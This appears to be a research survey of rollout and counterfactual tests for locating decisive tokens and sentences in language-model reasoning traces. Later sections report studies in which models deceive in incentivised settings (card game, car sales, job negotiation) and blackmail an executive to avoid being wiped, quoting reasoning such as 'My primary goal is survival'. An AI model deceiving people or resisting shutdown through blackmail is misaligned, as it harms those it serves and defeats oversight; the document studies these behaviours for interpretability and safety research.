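Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, filter out the lowest-entropy tokens in each sentence, substitute the others one by one, and regenerate only the rest of the sentence. With 20-token sentences, each continuation averages about 10 tokens, compared with 500 for full rollouts in a 1,000-token trace. They then measure how much the sentence's meaning and the model's next predictions have changed. A sentence can change its meaning without changing the final answer, so this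 method, too, finds candidates for a full rollout test.

Testing only the most uncertain positions can miss real decisions, such as the "7" at position B. It is safer to skip only the positions where the model is nearly certain. By the 1 − p limit, a researcher looking for shifts of at least 10 points can skip every token with a probability above 0.9 without missing any such shift. In Ko and colleagues' data, only about 22% of positions in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had an entropy above 0.325 nats. Below that level, the top choice always has a probability above 0.9, so this filter would remove more than three quarters of the positions. It would also have prevented the 207 false alarms at near-certain tokens.

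The filter must use the probability of the token in the trace, because an improbable token can have a large effect even where entropy is low. It must also calculate that probability with the same temperature and other decoding settings as the rollouts.

The guarantee applies only to resampling tests. If the "7" at position B had a probability of 5%, the filter would skip that position in a trace with a "3" there, although the model would write the bad "7" in one run out of 20. To explain why runs fail, or to find places where a different token would have helped, a researcher has to keep many of the positions that this filter removes.

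### A budget for a two-stage search

Suppose we want to find any token in a 1,000-token trace that lowers the success probability from 60% to 40%, with about an 80% chance of detecting it and at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. This takes about 270 rollouts at every position. At an average of 500 tokens per rollout, the total is 135 million tokens.

A two-stage search can start by skipping all tokens with a probability above 0.9, which leaves about 220. The researcher next runs 64 rollouts before and 64 after each of these and keeps any token with a measured fall of at least 10 points. This deliberately loose threshold catches a real 20-point fall about 88% of the time, but it also lets through up to 13% of tokens with no effect, or about 28 of the 220. The researcher then runs about 230 fresh rollouts before and after each of the 30 or so tokens that passed.

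| Search | Prefixes tested | Rollouts from each | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every position, one stage | 1,000 | 270 | 135 million |
| Two stages: screening | 440 | 64 | 14 million |
| Two stages: confirmation | 60 | 230 | 7 million |

The two-stage search uses about 21 million tokens, less than a sixth as many. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because neighboring tokens can share rollouts and sorting by first token makes the screening more precise.

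Because the filter removes a fixed share of positions, the number of tokens generated still grows with the square of the trace's length. The same search on a 10,000-token trace would take more than 2 billion tokens. For traces that long, researchers first need to narrow the search to a short stretch, either by halving the search range or by testing whole sentences, and then test single tokens only within that stretch.

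## Is a single token the right unit to test?

Researchers can test a whole sentence the same way as a token, by comparing rollouts from just before it with rollouts from just after it. This takes far fewer rollouts per trace, and some researchers consider the sentence a more natural unit of reasoning. But the result doesn't show which word in the sentence made the difference.

The change in success probability over a sentence is the sum of the changes at its tokens. If a sentence has k tokens, and S(i) is the success probability after the first i of them, then

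S(k) − S(0) = Σ ( S(i) − S(i − 1) )

where the sum runs from i = 1 to k. Small changes in the same direction add up to a large one, while a fall and an equal rise cancel out.

### The case for sentences

The reasoning traces studied in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. With 100 rollouts per position, testing every sentence of such a trace takes about 30 million generated tokens, while testing every token would take about 885 million.

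A choice can also span several words. On a question about animal remains, one thinking model's success rate started at 5–15%. It rose to 30–50% when the model generated a reference to a study of isotopes in teeth, and to nearly 100% when it generated the study's findings.

Testing one token at a time can miss a change that builds up over several tokens. Suppose six consecutive tokens in a sentence each lower the success probability by 6 points, taking it from 68% to 32%. With 64 rollouts per position, Ko and colleagues' rule for cliff tokens would flag each token only about 2% of the time. The same rule applied to the whole sentence would detect the 36-point fall about 93% of the time.

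A third argument is that a model that checks its work can undo a bad token. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that when researchers put an error into one reasoning step, the model corrected it in 27% of the continuations. Rollouts already account for this, because the continuations sampled after a bad token include those that correct it. Self-correction therefore doesn't invalidate a token test, but it shrinks each token's effect, so more rollouts are needed to detect it.

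Longer units have the same problem. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports negative results from deleting single steps or replacing them with filler. It attributes these results to redundancy in the reasoning, which lets the model recover the answer from other steps. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that the content of a deleted sentence may also reappear later in the text.

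### The case for tokens

Models sample one token at a time, so a substitution test on a token can use a list of candidates with known probabilities. There is no such list for sentences. At 0.3 nats per token, a 29-token sentence typically has a probability of about one in 6,000, so 100 resamples will rarely include the original wording. Two differently worded sentences can also mean the same thing, so the researcher needs some way to judge whether a resampled sentence differs in meaning from the original.

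A reader who knows that a particular sentence lowered the success probability may be able to spot the cause, such as a second 7 in a factorization. But few readers would suspect the opening parenthesis that changed the leading answer to GPT-3.5's electricity problem. Training on pairs of alternatives, as the phi-4 developers did, also requires knowing the exact token. Even tests of four-token chunks missed most of Ko and colleagues' cliff tokens, although noise may explain many of those misses.

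Decisions may not line up with the boundaries between steps, either. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) presents a method that starts new branches of reasoning at selected tokens. On AIME 2024 problems, 83% of these tokens came right after a key step or in the middle of one, for example partway through an equation. This is only suggestive, because key steps may make up most of a solution.

Longer spans of text tend to get higher importance scores. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) found a correlation of 0.56 between length and importance score across 13,737 spans from 1,467 solutions, so a ranking of sentences by importance partly reflects their length.

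Switching to longer units doesn't solve the problems with entropy. According to *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026), high-entropy tokens cluster in a few short stretches, and choosing branch points by the entropy of whole sentences spreads the points out. With sentence entropy, 12.9% of pairs of branch points were no more than 5% of the trace's length apart. About 10% of randomly chosen pairs would be that close, so the spacing is close to random. Spreading out the branch points may help a model explore, but it isn't evidence that the chosen sentences matter.

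*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) gives the example of a 67,117-character trace, with 16 completions sampled from each of its 128 line breaks. Six of the ten branch points chosen by entropy were in the last part of the trace, where every completion was already correct and the uncertainty was only about wording.

### How *Thought Anchors* tests a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues use the term "thought anchor" for a sentence with an outsized influence on the rest of the reasoning. To find such sentences, they tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 1,000 problems from the MATH dataset and chose ten difficult ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one wrong solution to each problem, and tested every sentence S up to the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer:

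1. They sampled 100 rollouts from just before S, so that each began with a new sentence T.
2. They sampled 100 rollouts from just after S.
3. They discarded the rollouts from before S in which T had much the same meaning as S.
4. They compared the final answers in the remaining rollouts with those from after S.

A small model converted each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that meanings could be compared. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower when the sentences differ more in meaning. The redrawn sentence T counted as different from the original sentence S if their similarity was below 0.8, the median for such pairs in the data.

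The importance of S is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two outcome distributions:

importance(S) = Σ P(a) ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

Here P(a) is the share of rollouts ending in answer a when S is replaced by a sentence with a different meaning, and Q(a) is the share when S is kept. The importance is 0 if the two distributions are identical.

Suppose 80% of rollouts after S end in 19 and 20% end in 20, while after a different sentence the shares are 30% and 70%. The importance of S is

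0.3 ln(0.3 / 0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7 / 0.2) = 0.58 nats

If half of the redrawn sentences had the same meaning as S and the researchers kept them, P would be 55% and 45%, and the importance would drop to 0.16 nats because the similar sentences reduce the difference. An appendix to the paper suggests the opposite, that the unfiltered version may overestimate the importance of sentences that the model keeps rewriting in similar words. The filter changes the method from a resampling test to something close to a substitution test.

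### Which sentences mattered most?

GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types. Planning sentences and those that expressed doubt or backtracked had the highest average importance. Recalled facts and calculations scored lower, although calculations were the most common type, at 33% of sentences. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed a similar pattern on the same ten problems.

In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five base-16 digits at four bits each would give 20, but the first 6 is 110 in binary, which needs only three bits, so the answer is 19. The model started out working toward 20, and its probability of answering correctly fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it set out to convert the number to decimal first, and the probability rose sharply.

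An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model hasn't done the conversion yet. When Bogdan and colleagues tried this method on all the traces, calculations had the greatest effect. With rollouts, the credit goes instead to the plan that led to a calculation.

The low score for calculations may partly come from the filter. An embedding model would probably give "2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13" and "2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13" nearly identical embeddings. The filter would then discard the rollouts with the other digit, which are needed to tell whether the digit mattered.

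Sampling noise, by contrast, probably narrows the measured gap between plans and calculations. Even if S has no effect, its estimated importance averages about 0.01 nats with two possible answers and 100 rollouts on each side. If the filter leaves only 10 of the redrawn rollouts, the average rises to about 0.06 nats. Redrawn calculations were more often similar to the original than redrawn plans were, so the filter left fewer rollouts for calculations, and noise should have inflated their scores more.

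Bogdan and colleagues also measured how much the model attended to each sentence later on, and what changed when they blocked that attention. Plans and expressions of doubt stood out in the attention measure too, along with self-checks. But sentence by sentence, both measures agreed only weakly with the rollouts, with average rank correlations of 0.22 for attention and 0.20 for blocking, so they support the broad pattern more than the score of any one sentence.

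The researchers consider their resampling similar to Forking Paths Analysis, except that they test sentences and focus on reasoning models. On difficult multiple-choice questions, they found that a reasoning version of Llama-3.3-70B wrote about ten times as many sentences as the ordinary version did when told to think step by step. They suspect that reasoning models also backtrack more after mistakes, which would change what parts of a trace affect the answer. They also argue that sentences are easier to sort by function than tokens. Only this last argument favors sentences over tokens. The longer traces and suspected backtracking are good reasons to study reasoning models separately.

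### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Du and colleagues divided solutions into steps at blank lines and defined a step's importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

A(x, s) = V(x + s) − V(x)

V(x) is the expected reward from prefix x, where a rollout earns 1 if its answer matches the original solution's and 0 otherwise, so the advantage is the result of a resampling test. Unlike KL divergence, it distinguishes steps that move the model toward that answer from steps that move it away, and it is unaffected by shifts among other answers.

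Like any resampling test, a step-level test scores a necessary step at zero if the model would always write it. As with tokens, dividing the advantage by the probability of writing a different step would give the difference in expected outcome between the step and its alternatives. Du and colleagues didn't measure this difference because they saw no simple way to decide when two steps are the same.

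They sampled 50 rollouts per step and called a step consequential if it changed the expected reward by more than 10 points with at least 95% probability. To reduce noise, they pooled rollouts from the stretches before and after a jump where the expected reward stayed flat. When they split the rollouts into two halves, 97% to 99% of the steps selected with one half passed again with the other. For tests that compared only neighboring steps, the figure was 10% to 36%. Pooling would help with single tokens too, so this result supports pooling but doesn't show that steps are a better unit than tokens.

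Only 1.8% of steps in Qwen3-1.7B's solutions were consequential with thinking mode off, and about 0.5% with it on. In correct solutions with thinking mode on, calculations and expressions of doubt were the types of step most often consequential. Calculations ranked lower in *Thought Anchors*. The filter may be one reason for the difference, but the studies also used different models, problems and measures.

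Du and colleagues then asked other language models, called judges, to pick out the consequential steps, giving them the question, the correct answer and the full solution, but not the rollouts. They also trained versions of these models, called critics, on rollout results from other solutions.

The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a ranking puts the consequential steps first. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the fraction of steps that are consequential. Qwen3-1.7B generated the solutions with thinking mode off.

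| Who ranked the steps | Solutions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | All | about 0.02 |
| Best judge, Qwen3.6-27B | All | 0.065 |
| Trained critics | Wrong | 0.28 to 0.30 |
| Trained critics | Correct | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Half of the rollouts, checked against the other half | All | about 0.6 |

The same contrast appears among the 0.5% of steps the critics ranked highest, of which 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong solutions but only 8% to 16% in correct ones. The critics may do better on wrong solutions because the consequential step there is often the one that states the final answer. So although sentences and steps are much easier to read than single tokens, a plausible reading of a correct solution can't replace rollouts.

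Step-level tests can also show whether the reasoning mattered at all. Du and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B on 100 online posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. In 58% of its responses, at least one step was consequential. When the prompt mentioned that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong, the share fell to 15%, because the hint had usually determined the answer before the model began to reason.

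### Where does a model commit to deception?

Rollout tests work outside mathematics if the outcome can be classified reliably. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, used them to find the sentence at which a model commits to deceiving someone. They built five settings that reward deception without instructing the model to deceive. In each setting, a program can check the model's behavior against the facts.

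| Setting | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Card game | Playing cards that don't match the announced rank |
| Maze guide, paid per instruction | Recommending a move that isn't on a shortest path |
| Investment advice | Recommending the worst product, which pays the highest commission |
| Car sales | Hiding or playing down a known defect |
| Job negotiation | Claiming a better rival offer than the real one |

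For each starting situation, they kept one honest and one deceptive trace. They then sampled 50 continuations from each of several sentence boundaries and counted how many ended in deception. A binary search found the first tested boundary where more than 50% of continuations were deceptive, and eight further splits narrowed down where the deception rate rose most. They tested only 14 or 15 boundaries per trace, but the whole project still generated 91.5 billion tokens for 100,000 traces and took about six weeks on 24 GPUs.

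They called a sentence a commitment juncture if it raised or lowered the deception rate by more than 30 points.

| Model | Deceptive traces with a sharp rise | Honest traces with a sharp fall |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 40.6% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 71.0% |

On average, the first juncture came between 52% and 67% of the way through the reasoning. But in three of the four models, most deceptive traces had no sharp rise. In those traces, deception may have become likely gradually or been likely from the start. The 30-point threshold is about three standard errors, so noise alone would rarely exceed it at any one boundary. However, the search favors the largest measured rises, and noise will have exaggerated some of them.

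Human readers could recognize many of the junctures. Merrill and Srivastava showed excerpts from 100 deceptive traces to five crowd workers each. The majority predicted deception in 26% of cases when the excerpt ended just before the juncture, and in 79% when it included the juncture. This task was easier than the one Du and colleagues gave their judges, because the changes were larger and each excerpt stopped close to the sentence in question.

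The wording that marked a juncture differed between settings. Classifiers trained on the wording from four settings did little better than chance in the fifth, while those trained on the model's internal activity did better. Merrill and Srivastava also altered the internal activity of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for 50 tokens, starting just before a juncture. This lowered the average deception rate from 63% to 52%, so knowing which sentence to target was enough to reduce deception modestly.

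The labels describe actions rather than intentions. In the maze, for example, an honest mistake about the shortest path counts as deception.

### Choosing a unit

Tokens are the right unit for comparing rollouts with entropy, for training on pairs of alternatives, and for finding slips such as a wrong digit. Sentences or steps are usually more practical for explaining a long trace. Testing them takes fewer rollouts, and a change too gradual to detect at any one token may be clear over a whole sentence.

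Some changes are too gradual to trace even to a single step. Du and colleagues studied wrong answers from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode on. In 59% of these responses, the chance of the model giving its final answer rose gradually, with no single step responsible for half of the rise. One step accounted for at least half in only 24%. For most of these wrong responses, a longer passage would be a better unit than a step.

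A researcher can also test sentences first, then test every token in the few sentences that matter. For a trace as long as those in *Thought Anchors*, the sentence tests require generating 30 million tokens, and testing every token in three sentences adds about 18 million. The total is less than 6% of the number generated when testing every token in the trace.

This search can miss a harmful token if the model recovers from it before the sentence ends, just as the phi-4 developers' search by halves can if the model recovers before the segment ends. It can also miss a harmful token that the model might have written but didn't, such as the "7" at position B, which only a substitution test would reveal.

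## When does a rollout test mislead even with enough samples?

More rollouts reduce sampling noise, but they don't fix a test that compares the wrong texts, counts the wrong outcome or uses different settings from those the model will run with.

### Ideas that come back

A rollout test can understate a step's effect when the model generates the same step later anyway. Suppose a trace contains the step "convert to decimal", and 80% of rollouts from just after that step succeed. When researchers resample from just before it, three quarters of the rollouts include the conversion later and still succeed 80% of the time. The other quarter never include it and succeed 20% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%, so the step seems to raise the success rate by only 15 percentage points, although the rate is 60 points lower in rollouts that never include the conversion.

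The 15 points measure how much it mattered that the model wrote the step at that position, but not how much the solution depends on the idea in that step.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues measured how persistently ideas return after resampling. They resampled from a sentence and searched the new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the two were similar enough, they resampled again from the later sentence. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds it took until no similar sentence appeared. They then calculated importance as in *Thought Anchors*, but used only continuations in which nothing similar reappeared.

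They applied this to a test scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The emails reveal that an executive is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Some models blackmail him by threatening to expose the affair. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 traces that led to blackmail and ran 100 rollouts per sentence.

Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, at about one to four rounds. Their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003 nats, which is a shift of two to four percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. All types of sentence looked about equally important by the ordinary measure, but sentences that formed a plan stood out after the researchers excluded continuations in which the idea returned.

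The high score for plans is partly a result of the method. A model that sends a blackmail email has usually planned it first, so excluding every continuation with a similar plan also excludes most of the blackmail. Similarly, "So the answer is 19" would get a very high score, because rollouts without such a sentence rarely answer 19. The self-preservation result is less open to this objection, since a model can write a blackmail email without stating that it must survive.

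### Text the model would not have written

A substitution test can force any token into a trace, including one the model would almost never sample. If the model writes "3" with 99.99% probability, forcing an "8" there may ruin the solution, but an error this rare accounts for almost none of the model's failures.

One remedy is to sample the replacement from the model's own distribution. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) set the original token's probability to zero, rescaled the others and sampled from the most probable of them. This avoids absurd words, but some positions have no natural alternative. If the original token has a probability of 99.99%, for example, every replacement is rare.

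Whole sentences raise the same problem. Researchers have often tested a chain of thought by inserting a sentence of their own, which makes the text off-policy. *Thought Branches* compares such edits with on-policy ones, using sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. For the off-policy edits, the researchers wrote the sentences by hand or copied them from another model's trace or a different trace by the same model. For the on-policy edits, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

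The off-policy edits mostly changed the blackmail rate very little, while the on-policy edits had larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail entirely. The researchers also checked how often the model carried on as if the inserted sentence weren't there, both in the blackmail scenario and in a similar whistleblowing scenario and mathematics problems.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Ignored: blackmail | Ignored: whistleblowing | Ignored: mathematics |
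|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model's trace | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Sampled at this position | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In both decision scenarios, the model ignored the sampled sentences less often than any other kind. In mathematics, it ignored them most often and the handwritten sentences least often. The researchers suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a strategic argument does. So an off-policy edit doesn't always understate an effect, and its bias can vary with the kind of task.

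Conference slides for *Thought Branches* attribute the weak effects of off-policy edits to error correction, in which the model overwrites text that doesn't fit. The model has no record of who wrote a sentence, so if a researcher happened to write exactly the words the model would have sampled, the continuations would have the same distribution. The difference is in how well the words fit the text before them. "But I'm not sure" can follow almost anything, whereas a sampled sentence usually responds to what the model has just written.

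### Success rates near zero or one

A token can't lower a success rate much when the rate is already close to zero, and this can distort comparisons of cliff-token counts. In six of the seven models Ko and colleagues studied, wrong traces contained more cliff tokens on average than correct ones. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest model. One reason is that more than half of its wrong traces never had a high enough success probability for a cliff token. On AIME 2025, the success probability stayed below 5% throughout all 30 of its wrong traces, and none contained a cliff token. The model never had much chance of solving these hardest problems, but a reader who saw only the count might conclude that it made no decisive mistakes on them.

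The same kind of setback also looks smaller when the success rate is already close to zero. If a token cuts the odds of success to a ninth, a success rate of 50% falls to 10%, a drop of 40 points. A success rate of 5% falls to about 0.6%, a drop of 4.4 points. More rollouts would give a more precise estimate of the smaller drop but wouldn't make it larger. Comparing odds would show the same ninefold reduction in both cases, but the second setback still changes the result of only about four runs in 100.

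An early mistake can also hide a later one. If a model misreads the question and its success probability falls to zero, a later arithmetic error will have no measurable effect, even if it would have ruined a correct solution. To test the second error, a researcher has to repair the first, and the repaired text may be off-policy. Similarly, when the success rate is already near 100%, a helpful step such as a check adds almost nothing, even if it would rescue a doubtful solution.

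The usual remedy is to choose problems that the model solves some of the time, as the phi-4 developers did by limiting their search to success rates between 20% and 80%. The blackmail experiment had no such limit, and all 80 of its traces ended in blackmail. If the outcome was nearly settled early in many of them, that would help explain why the importance of self-preservation was lower than the roughly 0.01 nats that noise alone would normally add.

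### Which outcome to count

The result of a rollout test depends on which differences between rollouts the researcher counts. A test of correctness misses a token that replaces one wrong answer with another. A test that records the answer can also miss changes. The questions in *Forking Fast* were multiple-choice, so Bigelow and colleagues sorted every rollout into A, B, C, D or "Other". If a token changes the result of the model's calculation but the new result is still closest to option C, the outcome distribution stays the same.

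A decision token can also determine the method without affecting the answer. Suppose a model has to solve two equations with two unknowns. If it writes "Substitute", it solves one equation for x and inserts the result into the other. If it writes "Add", it combines the equations to eliminate x. If both methods succeed 90% of the time, a test of the final answer will show no effect, even though the choice shapes every line that follows. Classifying the rollouts by method and comparing the share that use each method after each word will reveal the effect.

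When the outcome is a kind of behavior, someone or something has to classify it. In the blackmail experiment, another language model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. Such a judge makes mistakes, and running more rollouts only repeats them. Suppose it wrongly labels a share a of the harmless responses as blackmail and misses a share b of the real blackmail. If these shares are the same before and after the token, then

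measured difference = (1 − a − b) × true difference

If the judge's false positive and false negative rates are both 10%, a true difference of 50 points appears as 40. The distortion is worse if the error rates depend on the token. For example, a token that makes the model write more politely could lower the measured blackmail rate only because the judge misses polite threats. Researchers can check for this by having people label a sample of responses generated with the token and a sample generated without it.

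### One set of decoding settings

Decoding settings change the probability of each token and can remove a decision altogether. In the worked example, the model writes "3" at position B with probability 0.9 and "7" with probability 0.1. The table shows what happens to the "7" under settings from several studies. Top-p sampling discards the least probable tokens, and a lower p discards more.

| Temperature | Top-p limit | Used for | Chance of "7" |
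|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | none | *Forking Fast* | 10% |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | Gemma-3, by Ko and colleagues | 10% |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | *Thought Branches* | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | Qwen3, by Ko and colleagues | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | Llama-3, by Ko and colleagues | 0% |

These figures assume that the software applies the temperature before the top-p limit, as is usual. At a temperature of 0.7, the probability of "3" rises to about 96%, which exceeds the top-p limit of 0.95, so the model never draws the "7" and has only one option at position B. A decision token found at one temperature may therefore not exist in a product that runs at another. Comparisons between model families can also partly reflect differences in their recommended settings.

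The base trace and the rollouts can also use different decoding settings. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues generated the base trace by greedy decoding and sampled the rollouts at temperature 1. A greedy trace contains only the model's top choices, so a resampling test on it cannot find a slip that came from drawing an unlikely token. A substitution test can still find an unlikely token that would cause a slip, if that token is among the candidates.

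A length limit can reverse a token's measured effect. Suppose that without a limit, 80% of rollouts would succeed after "Wait" and 60% after "So", but "Wait" leads to long checks. All the rollouts after "So" finish, while 40% of those after "Wait" reach the limit before they give an answer, regardless of whether they would have been right. If unfinished rollouts count as failures, the measured success rate after "Wait" is 0.6 × 80% = 48%, so "Wait" looks 12 points worse than "So" instead of 20 points better. Researchers can guard against this by counting unfinished rollouts as a separate outcome and raising the limit if there are many.

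The way text splits into tokens can also make a rollout test misleading. If a model writes 125 as a single token and a researcher cuts the text after "12", the model is unlikely to continue with "5", because the three digits nearly always formed one token in its training data. Storing the prefix as tokens instead of text avoids this. But a result about a token still applies only to models that split text the same way, since another model may write 125 as three tokens and choose each one separately.

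### What would this run have answered?

Researchers call these tests counterfactual, but the word can refer to two different questions. One is what the model could write after a changed token, and how often, which fresh rollouts can answer. The other is what this particular run would have written if one token had been different and every later random draw had stayed the same. To answer that, a researcher has to reuse the original run's random draws.

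Chatzi and colleagues do this with a sampling method called the Gumbel-max trick. At each position, the sampler draws a random number U(v) for every token v in the vocabulary and writes the token with the largest value of

ln p(v | x) + U(v)

Each U(v) equals −ln(−ln r), where r is a random number between 0 and 1. This formula makes each token's chance of being selected equal to its probability. All the randomness is in U(v), so anyone who saves these values can replay the run. To find the counterfactual text, the researchers change one token, recalculate the probabilities at each later position and reuse the saved values.

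For example, a model might say its favorite color is blue because it is "the color of the sea". If a researcher changes "blue" to "purple" and samples the rest of the answer with new random numbers, the model might thank the user for asking. Reusing the original random numbers would make it more likely to say that purple is the color of lavender. In an experiment with two models and 2,000 questions, the text after a changed token stayed closer to the original when the random numbers were reused than when new ones were drawn.

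The random numbers can also be obtained without a saved run. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) start from finished text and sample random numbers that would have produced it. They use these to study changes to the model itself, such as edits to its stored knowledge, rather than changes to a token.

The two approaches can disagree, as in this small example. Suppose a model gives its answer in the token right after "So" or "Thus". After "So", the answer is 25 with probability 0.6 and 22 with probability 0.4. After "Thus", the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The table shows the probability that the model would have answered 25 if it had written "Thus" instead of "So".

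| What the run answered after "So" | New random numbers | Same random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (60% of runs) | 70% | 100% |
| 22 (40% of runs) | 70% | 25% |
| Average over all runs | 70% | 70% |

If a run answered 25 when that answer had a 60% chance, the same random numbers will also produce 25 when its chance rises to 70%. Only a quarter of the runs that answered 22 would switch. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this method always makes the token that the run originally wrote more likely.

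Both approaches give the same averages, so they would measure the same 10-point effect of choosing "Thus" over "So". They differ only in individual runs. With new random numbers, two runs that both contain "So" give different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A different answer from a single fresh continuation is therefore no evidence that a changed token mattered.

### Does the question about one run have an answer?

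Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that fresh rollouts are the proper counterfactuals for a language model. On this view, sampling is meant to be truly random, and the programmer's method for producing the randomness is not part of the model. A run is then evidence only of what followed the text it contained. Every later token depends on all the text before it, so once an earlier token changes, the old draws carry no information about the new ones.

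The main objection to holding the random numbers fixed is that the result depends on the sampler. In an example adapted from Beckers, the original token leads to answers A, B and C with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and a different token leads to them with probabilities of 40%, 0% and 60%. The run in question answered B, so it would have answered A or C after the other token. The table includes the Gumbel method and a simpler sampler, which draws one random number between 0 and 1, goes down a list of answers, and picks the first one at which the running total of probabilities exceeds that number.

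| Method | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh rollouts | 40% | 60% |
| Same Gumbel numbers | 35% | 65% |
| Same single number, answers listed as A, B, C | 25% | 75% |
| Same single number, answers listed as B, A, C | 100% | 0% |

In the third row, the run answered B because its number was between 0.3 and 0.7. After the other token, numbers below 0.4 give A, which covers a quarter of that range. In the fourth row, the run's number must have been below 0.4, and all such numbers now give A. Nobody could tell these samplers apart in ordinary use, because each answer comes up just as often with one as with another. But reordering the list changes the counterfactual from mostly C to certainly A.

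Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the sampler. They chose the Gumbel method because it keeps the new text close to the old unless the probabilities shift in favor of different text. Beckers replies that this preference is useful for some purposes but poor for explanation, where researchers look for small changes that lead to very different results. For example, a model might pick a number from 1 to 1,000 at random. If a change to the prompt leaves all the numbers equally likely, the Gumbel method always gives the same number as before, while a fresh run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of repeating it.

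If a program uses a Gumbel sampler and someone saved its random numbers, there is a fact about what it would have written, but that fact depends on both the model and the sampler. The definition of a decision token refers only to the distribution of answers, so fresh rollouts are the right test for finding one. Reusing the same random numbers still helps reduce chance differences between two short texts. The benefit probably fades in a long trace, because each position has its own random numbers. If the changed text is one token longer, every later token is sampled with numbers originally used for its neighbor.

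### Where the answer changed, but not why

Even a perfect rollout test finds only where in the text the outcome changed. In the factorization of 1,092, the success probability fell when the model wrote a second 7. The rollouts don't show whether the network repeated the 7 it had just written, recalled the wrong factor, or divided incorrectly. Telling these apart requires measuring or changing the network's internal activity, starting from the token the test found.

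A cause can also be outside the tested text. In one *Thought Branches* experiment, multiple-choice questions came with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. The experiment used 40 questions on which the hint made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose the hinted answer. For each question, the researchers picked a trace that gave this answer without mentioning the hint. An ordinary rollout test would keep the hint in every prompt, so comparing rollouts before and after a token couldn't isolate the hint's influence.

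The researchers instead moved the first part of each trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. The more of the trace they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sharp rise at any one sentence. The hint caused these answers by influencing many small choices along the way, so no single token would explain them. For instance, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

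Similarly, the self-preservation finding is evidence that writing "My primary goal is survival" did little to produce the blackmail, but the researchers don't treat it as proof that self-preservation played no part. The prompt for every rollout included the emails about the shutdown, so a tendency to resist shutdown could have influenced all the rollouts without the model stating it.
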